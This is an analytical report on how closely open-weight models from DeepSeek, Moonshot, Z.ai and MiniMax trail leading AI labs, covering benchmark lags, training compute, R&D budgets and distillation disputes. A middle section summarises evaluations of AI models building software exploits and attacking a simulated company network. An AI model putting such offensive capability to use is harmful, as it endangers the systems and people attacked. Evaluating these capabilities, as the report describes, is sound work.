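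Training for the public tests may not fully explain why the gap is larger on the private ones. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score above 90% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The private tests are mostly harder, so they would show a larger gap even if nobody had trained for the public ones. V4 Pro also did badly on the security challenges, even though they are public.

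*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. It claims that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is sweeping, but it would explain how a follower could have a short lag on the tests of early 2025 and still have few paying users.

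Some errors make followers look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the open-weight models. Those companies sometimes introduce faults that lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private test of difficult mathematics. That access may have helped a closed model reach a threshold early, which would lengthen the measured lag.

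Poor hosting cannot explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Small choices in testing can still affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used Z.ai's instructions for formatting answers.

The table measures every lag from a public release or announcement, but Raschka points out that leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader holds a model back for three months, a follower's true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI's index also scores a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. Followers can have unreleased models too, and measuring from the publication of the parameters adds a little to their measured lag. Moonshot, for example, began offering Kimi K3 to users on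 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its parameters up to 11 days later.

Finally, all these measurements compare today's best follower with an older leader, so they include only gaps that a follower has already closed. They do not show how long a new closed model will stay ahead. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on 3 December 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The 93 days in the table are the lag in reaching 337, and no follower had yet matched 368. If followers are falling further behind, they will take longer than 93 days to match Fable 5.2.

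It is unclear whether followers are falling further behind. In the threshold analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found the gap narrowing in cyber skills, where open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a gap that narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

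With so few major releases and such different tests, a change of a month or two in how far followers trail is not much of a trend. Epoch AI's second average is slightly higher than its first, but it covers only five months, while the first covers almost three years. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but its later assessment lists no results for abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been weak, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. Raschka's figures go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

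### Kimi K3's missing exploits

A model can be only slightly behind on an index and still completely lack some ability. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on the general index that Raschka used. British and American government evaluators also tested it in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earned 57% in CAISI's tests earlier that month.

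By that measure, Kimi K3 was more than halfway to the leader. But it did not reach the last stage, a complete attack, for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average.

The evaluators also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about how well these attacks would work on well-protected companies.

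On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months old, but it trailed further on the simulated network attack. There it kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so its nearest equal was Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Still, the results fit the idea that followers trail further on long, connected tasks than on single problems.

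Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced with Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI independently reached a similar result in October. Its researchers got GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

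### The compute behind matching scores

Each pair below matches a follower's model with a leader's model of similar capability and compares their estimated training compute. The first pair comes from the October 2025 version of Epoch AI's list of index scores, which includes compute estimates for many models, and the next two come from the May 2026 version. The last pair combines CAISI's finding that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 with Epoch AI's compute estimates.

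| Follower's model | Leader's model | Time between releases | Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2 months | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 months | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | Under 6 months | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 11 |
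| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 7 |

R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet match most closely, scoring 142.2 and 142.0. They also match in the older version of the index, where both scored about three points lower. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 scored one or two points below the models they were paired with, which is within the margin of error.

The May 2025 version of R1 arrived more than five months after the first model at its level, OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.8 in December 2024. The gap is only three months when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is in the table because Epoch AI's list has a usable compute estimate for it and none for o1.

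These ratios are rough. GPT-5 would have used 4 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 if the true figure were a third of Epoch AI's guess, and 34 times as much if it were three times the guess. The ratio also depends on which model counts as the leader. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly above xAI's Grok 4, which by a speculative estimate used 5 × 10²⁶ operations without clearly outperforming its rivals. Using Grok 4 as the leader would give a ratio of 86.

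Even at face value, these ratios are too large for the delay alone to explain. With a catch-up efficiency of 3, waiting three months cuts the required compute by a factor of 1.3, and waiting six months cuts it by a factor of 1.7. R1 and Kimi K2.5 would each still need a six- or sevenfold saving from somewhere else. With a catch-up efficiency of 10, that other saving would still need to be about four- or fivefold.

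Distillation could explain some of the unexplained saving, and so could better engineering at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Leading developers may also have used extra compute to give their models abilities the index does not cover. On CAISI's broader tests, DeepSeek needed eight months and 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to reach GPT-5's level. Assuming the lower catch-up efficiency, that leaves only a threefold saving to explain. About half of the unexplained saving may therefore come from judging followers by tests that suit them.

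Leaders can also nearly match an earlier model with much less compute. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. It scored 140.8, about a point below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than six months earlier and took seven times as much compute. The margin of error is wide, but the result suggests that a ratio of 8 is not an advantage unique to followers.

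These ratios compare final training runs only, so the ratio between the companies' R&D compute could be much larger or smaller. The list also has no estimates for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Opus 4.6, or for followers such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, so the best-documented pairs are already old.

### How much a steady lag can reveal

The measurements are good evidence that followers have kept pace, but much weaker evidence of how they did it. For example, DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, while its training compute rose only from about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The best score overall rose by about 11 points in the same period. DeepSeek kept up with the frontier for a year with almost flat training compute, which seems to contradict the calculation that such a follower would fall about seven months further behind.

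A steady lag would contradict the formula if the leaders' training runs had grown fivefold in that time, but the runs behind the best scores may have grown much less. Epoch AI's estimate of training compute for GPT-5 is only 2.4 times its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out the year before. Much of the progress in 2025 came from training models to reason, and DeepSeek could adopt that method without a much larger run. If the leaders were not using their extra compute on bigger final runs, the gap in training compute barely widened, and the formula predicts a steady lag.

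Over a longer period, DeepSeek's runs did grow. V4 Pro used about three times as much compute as V3 had 16 months earlier, or roughly 2.2-fold growth a year. If frontier runs return to fivefold growth and catch-up efficiency stays at 3, a follower growing at DeepSeek's rate should fall about three and a half months further behind each year. The existing measurements are too noisy to show whether the lag has been growing or shrinking, so they can't rule this out.

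There are also hints that more compute shortens the lag. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by only 71 days, and Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 used about a tenth as much compute and trailed by 130 days. Meta's closed model Muse Spark, from April 2026, was about two months behind on Epoch AI's index, while open-weight models averaged six months behind on the same strict comparison. Meta is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, although nobody has published an estimate of how much compute Muse Spark took to train. However, Moonshot has far fewer chips than Meta, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by only 64 days at its release.

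## What leaders and followers spend on compute

In the matched pairs above, the followers' final training runs used between a seventh and an eleventh of the leaders' compute. The accounts of a few companies give a rough idea of what developers spend on everything else, from experiments to serving users.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most widely quoted figure for what a follower needs is $5.576 million, the estimated cost of training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections to each other. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. The company calculated the cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

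DeepSeek's figure is roughly what one more run would cost a developer that already had the design, code, data and access to the chips. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four earlier models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4.

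A rental price also assumes that somebody else has bought the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run used up about $40 million worth of hardware and electricity, but the hardware cost $800 million to buy. A developer that can rent avoids most of that outlay. Money may not be the main difficulty for a developer that can't. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

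Another company with the same chips might also need more hours than DeepSeek did. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of engineering as well as DeepSeek. The $5.6 million figure is sound for the final run, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to get there or what a newcomer would spend.

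### The share that goes to final runs

DeepSeek has not published its total spending on R&D compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose theirs before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay to develop a model some months before they release it.

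Epoch AI's database gives the training compute of most of these models in operations. To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu used this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. An H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

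Utilisation and price are both uncertain, so the researchers repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Most utilisation values for ordinary training were between 15% and 35%, and most prices were between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Trial-and-error training uses chips less efficiently, but it is unclear by how much. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

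DeepSeek-V3 can be used to check the formula because DeepSeek published the chip-hours. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. With their ranges for utilisation and price, the formula gives a cost of $2.6 million to $12 million. DeepSeek's own figure is about twice the low end and half the high end. Errors of that size would not average out across a company's models, because Denain and Wu apply the same utilisation and price to all of them in each repetition.

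The last two columns of the table follow from their central estimates.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

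If DeepSeek's final run took a similar share, developing V3 would have required between $25 million and $58 million of compute. This is only a rough guide, because a company's total includes research unrelated to its current models. Cottier and colleagues, who studied individual models developed up to 2023, assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. That would put V3 at $7 million to $22 million.

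The table also suggests that comparing only final runs understates the gap between the companies. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs, but 41 times as much on the rest of its R&D compute. Compared with Z.ai, it spent 18 times as much on final runs and 24 times as much on the rest.

### Do followers skip the experiments?

If followers can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many of its experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute than of the leader's.

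MiniMax fits this prediction. For each dollar it spends on final runs, it spends about a third as much as OpenAI on everything else. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its split between the two is close to OpenAI's.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run for Hailuo 02, which generates video, cost between $5 million and $51 million. The top of that range exceeds their central estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs combined. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of R&D compute falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That understates the share for the other models, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. If Hailuo accounted for a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

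Z.ai's share may be too high, because the $216 million covers only compute it bought from other companies, not hardware it owns. All three shares measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Even with perfect accounts, the test would be hard to interpret. A company may run few experiments because it is short of chips, whether or not it has learned anything from the leader. A company that saves compute by copying might use it to test its own ideas, which would leave the share of its compute that goes to experiments unchanged. Denain and Wu accept that three companies are too few to settle the question.

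### What it takes to invent a method

A follower that wants to invent methods as well as copy them needs compute for research. To estimate how much, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the original paper and recorded the peak speed of the hardware.

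The innovations took surprisingly little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, the same as Karpathy's $73 nanochat run. Half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2. Barnett's figures for all 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

Nine of the innovations required almost no computation. Most of these produce a mathematically identical result faster, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check whether its quality suffers. Testing them can still require many chips at once. One method of dividing a model among chips took a negligible number of operations, but the researchers used hardware with a combined peak speed of about 480 H100s.

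DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, though this count may exaggerate its contribution because developers tend to cite their own work. The published experiments behind those five took 5.4 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $900,000 at the rate DeepSeek gives for V3's final run. A follower of DeepSeek's size can therefore afford to invent. For the other 12 innovations, DeepSeek had to pay only for whatever tests it ran before adopting them.

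These figures leave out most of the compute used to search for innovations, because papers seldom describe the experiments that failed. The Yale students who set a speedrun record tried a couple of dozen changes to find one that helped. If each innovation on Barnett's list had required 25 attempts of similar size, the total compute would be 11 times that of V3's final run. The number 25 is only an illustration, but it shows how a company could spend most of its compute on research while each published success appears to have needed little.

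Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced a method, not the later work that showed whether it worked in larger models. The list excludes methods that leading companies have kept secret and everything after pre-training, such as training models to reason. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might still have found the same methods by running smaller trials and stopping the unpromising ones sooner.

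Inventing is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations, about 60 times as many as GPT-2's training. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

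At V3's rate, 10²⁴ operations would cost $1.7 million. That is a lot for a university department, but only about 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods dramatically, and that rival countries probably have enough hardware to invent them despite American export controls. This is plausible for any single method, but a leader with 20 or 40 times the budget can test many more methods.

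### Imitation in older industries

Economists studied the cost of copying long before language models existed. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, compared the cost of developing and launching 48 new products with the cost of imitating each one legally. The products came from American companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Imitations had already appeared for 34 of them, and the innovating companies supplied detailed estimates for the other 14.

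On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about half of the products, though, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original.

Imitation cost at least as much as innovation for about one product in seven. This was often because the innovator had know-how from making related products, and rivals could not find that know-how in its patents or easily get it elsewhere. The engineering know-how that let DeepSeek train V3 in so few chip-hours may be similarly hard to acquire. DeepSeek described many of its techniques, but other developers still have to make them work.

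Patents gave limited protection. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products quicker and cheaper to copy, because the company would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

If imitation cost 65% of the original in AI too, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could copy only about 15% of what the leader produced. The measured lags suggest that followers have done much better than that. This may be partly because Mansfield and colleagues counted the whole cost of bringing a product to market, including factories and marketing, which an imitator also has to pay for, while the AI comparisons usually count only the compute for a final run. An AI follower can also save compute by waiting and by training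 on the leader's outputs.

The AI comparisons may also set a lower standard for a successful copy. A drug company's imitation has to do the same job as the original to sell, but an AI model can match the leader's score without matching all of the leader's abilities. The survey is evidence that the cost of copying varies enormously from product to product, even within the same few industries, but it is too old, and what it measured is too different, to provide a ratio for AI.

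### Budgets in 2026

The leaders' budgets have grown so much that the figures for 2024 already look small. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in total for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The table gives capacity as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
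| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, so its capacity grew 17-fold in two years. The largest developer has less than three times the capacity of the fifth-largest, and differences of this size do not seem to decide which has the best model. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's capacity, but its Claude Fable 5.1 set the level that Kimi K3.1 Pro later reached.

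OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. The 2026 figure works out to about $5.7 million an hour, slightly more than the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

Anthropic's compute costs have risen even faster. They rose to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that they equaled 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. These figures exaggerate the growth in Anthropic's capacity, because Anthropic spent $5 billion of the third-quarter total on short-term compute at higher prices than it usually pays.

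Both companies plan to spend far more. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. Neither company has yet earned the money to pay for this planned spending.

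At this scale, a follower may be unable to afford even a very cheap imitation. If OpenAI again divides its compute about evenly between R&D and users, it will spend about $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026. A follower that could repeat this work for a hundredth of the cost would need $250 million to copy this one leader. That is more than either MiniMax or Z.ai spent on all its R&D compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined. A follower that could repeat the work for a tenth of the cost would need $2.5 billion.

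The leaders' spending also grows while the follower is catching up. The saving from waiting applies to the leader's old budget, so a follower that could repeat OpenAI's 2024 research for a hundredth of the cost would need only $50 million, which MiniMax and Z.ai could both afford. The same hundredfold saving would not be enough for them to match OpenAI's larger 2026 spending.

A follower with enough money might not have to build its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute is still used outside the leading laboratories. But Epoch expects those laboratories to take a much larger share within a few years, which could leave less for anyone else to rent.

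### Compute for users

A company can spend less on developing a model by copying another one, but every answer the copy gives still takes compute. The next table shows how three companies divided their compute spending in 2025. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports of the company's internal projections.

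| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Share for users | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| Anthropic's R&D compute as a multiple, at annual rates | – | 22 | 11 |
| Anthropic's compute for users as a multiple, at annual rates | – | 53 | 150 |

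MiniMax's $142 million for nine months is slightly more than the $141 million Denain and Wu give for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. Either the two figures are based on different definitions of R&D compute, or one is slightly wrong. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with Anthropic.

If MiniMax could get a perfect copy of Anthropic's models for free, it would avoid the $4.1 billion of R&D compute. But to serve Anthropic's customers at Anthropic's cost, it would still need $2.7 billion of compute, about 14 times what it spends on R&D compute each year. A more efficient model would reduce that cost, and DeepSeek designed V3's attention mechanism partly for this purpose. But DeepSeek published the design, so leaders can use it too.

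Followers can avoid much of this cost by releasing open-weight models and letting other companies run them. The gap in compute for users looks so large partly because, when another company hosts GLM or a MiniMax model, the compute does not appear in the developer's accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai also have fewer customers.

In the short run, a follower with few customers can use a larger share of its chips for research. Z.ai put 95% of its compute spending into R&D and Anthropic about 60%, so Anthropic's advantage is 18-fold in total compute but only 11-fold in R&D compute. OpenAI has also had to divide its compute between research and customers, and the share that went to R&D fell from 2024 to 2025.

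But customers also pay for the next generation of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent a total of $2.20 for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent $2.60, based on the totals in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). MiniMax spent $5.90 and Z.ai $11.60 in the periods the table covers, so they depended much more on investors.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion by the third quarter of 2026. That revenue covered its entire $9.9 billion compute bill, for both research and serving users, but other expenses still left the company with an operating loss. A follower that builds a model as good as the leader's but lets other companies serve it gives up much of the income that could pay for a larger training run.

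## Cases of followers catching up, falling behind and losing access

Z.ai has stayed about six months behind companies that spend many times as much on compute, but its accounts and its lag don't show how. Individual cases are better evidence of causes because something changes at a known date. A leader may show that a new method works, or a follower may lose its chips or its access to a leader's models.

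### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI explained that o1 learned to reason by trial and error and did better with more time to think, but it kept the details of the training secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview.

DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's o1, but that ratio has little to do with copying. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated o1's compute by assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which accounted for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The ratio therefore mostly reflects the difference in training compute between GPT-4o and V3. Once it had V3, DeepSeek needed less than a fifth of R1's total compute to follow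 OpenAI in building a reasoning model, plus whatever its experiments took.

This made reasoning an easy breakthrough to follow, because DeepSeek could add it to a model it already had. If o1's abilities had come from an initial training run ten times larger, DeepSeek would have needed far more compute to copy them, however well it understood the method.

Release dates can also be misleading. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic had the capability long before DeepSeek did, even though its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a month after R1. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put DeepSeek more than four months behind.

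It is also unclear how much DeepSeek worked out for itself. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. DeepSeek could not simply have copied reasoning that OpenAI did not display, but ordinary answers would still have been useful for training R1. Some analysts look for such borrowing by comparing the phrases that different models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

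### AlphaFold 2 without the paper

The academics who built RoseTTAFold had no bulk access to AlphaFold 2's outputs and no paper describing it. They published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind. Until then they knew DeepMind's system only in outline. It was a single trainable network that took the sequences of related proteins and produced a finished structure. It used attention, and one of its parts handled rotations of the protein consistently. They did not know the exact design, the training objective or which training techniques had mattered.

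RoseTTAFold's training used 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips for four weeks, or about 43,000 chip-hours. It came within ten percentage points of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and much of the difference may be because some details of AlphaFold 2 were still unpublished when RoseTTAFold was developed. AlphaFold 2 used about twice as much compute, and Ho guesses that it also made better use of it.

The case is good evidence that an outline of the leader's method can be enough for a follower to get close to the leader's results, but weak evidence that followers can do this without much compute, because DeepMind had not used much either. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

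### What it is worth to know that something works

A leader's public success can raise the expected return on a follower's experiments even if the leader explains nothing. Suppose a method would be worth $50 million to a developer, and the experiments to find it would cost $10 million and have a one in ten chance of succeeding. The expected return is only $5 million, so the developer doesn't run them. If a rival then shows that the method works, the chance of success might rise to one in two and the expected return to $25 million, which would make the same $10 million experiments worth running. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first one did.

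An outline saves more compute because it rules out experiments. If one of 25 equally promising designs works, a developer that tests them in random order needs 13 attempts on average. If it knows the working design is one of five, it needs three on average. Neither kind of knowledge makes the final training run smaller, so both help most when the search uses most of the compute.

Leaders also get a limited benefit from each other's successes. Ho cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is not the same as research cost, but an effect this small gives little reason to expect copying to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

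R1 and RoseTTAFold are also famous because they succeeded. A company that tried and failed to reproduce o1 would have had little reason to announce it, so these cases show how quickly a follower can catch up but not how long it usually takes.

### More compute and no lead

Training compute alone does not decide which model leads. Epoch AI estimates that xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, 7.6 times its estimate for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0 on the capability index, higher than Grok 4's 147.4.

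The scores are too close to show that GPT-5 was better, since their margins of error overlap (144 to 154 and 146 to 158). But xAI's compute gave it no clear lead, even though a 7.6-fold compute advantage should equal 22 months of better methods at a catch-up efficiency of 3. Both compute estimates are speculative. If the figure for Grok 4 is three times too high and the one for GPT-5 is three times too low, GPT-5 took slightly more compute.

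xAI was only two years old when it released Grok 4, which scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. A great deal of compute seems to have helped xAI reach the frontier, although it did not keep it there. Followers that are weaker in either compute or methods can use the other to make up for it.

Alibaba's models are a smaller example. By a speculative estimate, Qwen3-Max took three times as much compute as a version of Qwen3-235B from two months earlier, but it scored slightly lower, at 144.9 against 145.8. The smaller model was a reasoning model, while the version of Qwen3-Max that Epoch AI scored did not reason at length. Reasoning, the newer method, improved the score at least as much as the extra compute did.

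Meta has had large amounts of compute for longer than xAI. At the end of 2025, Meta had the equivalent of about a million H100s, compared with Anthropic's 1.2 million. The estimates are too uncertain to show which company had more. Yet Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and its Muse Spark in April 2026 each trailed the leaders by about two months. Muse Spark scored 155.1 when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 157.7.

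Compute is therefore not sufficient for leading, but it may be necessary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most compute in Epoch AI's estimates and the top scores on its May 2026 index. No developer with a tenth of their compute has led the index. However, leading also helps a company get more compute, because the best model attracts customers and investors who pay for more chips.

### What Anthropic accused its followers of

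In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had attributed each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, based on technical records and in some cases information from other companies.

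MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The campaigns targeted Claude's strengths, such as coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. Besides collecting answers to train on, the companies could use Claude to create practice problems for trial-and-error training. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and this kind of training requires many graded answers.

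Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is some of the best evidence that followers value access to the newest models, not just good ones.

The capability the companies gained is much harder to estimate. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, DeepSeek collected about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it had used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Moonshot collected over 20 times as much from Claude as DeepSeek did. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V3.2, released within a month of each other at the end of 2025, scored 145.6 and 146.5 respectively. Each took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

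If Claude's outputs had been the main reason these companies kept up, Moonshot should have done better than DeepSeek for the same compute. The comparison is rough, because some of the exchanges may have come too late to help either model, DeepSeek may have collected more from OpenAI, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the number of exchanges is a good measure of how much a company benefited.

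Anthropic went further, arguing that the followers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models and so does not show that export controls have failed. This is plausible for some abilities, but the exchange counts alone do not support it, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and wanted tighter controls. Anthropic also argued that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, which makes the controls more useful. That point is sound, since a follower has to train on what it collects.

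### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 renewed the dispute in July. It was about three months behind the frontier on a general index. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models ever.

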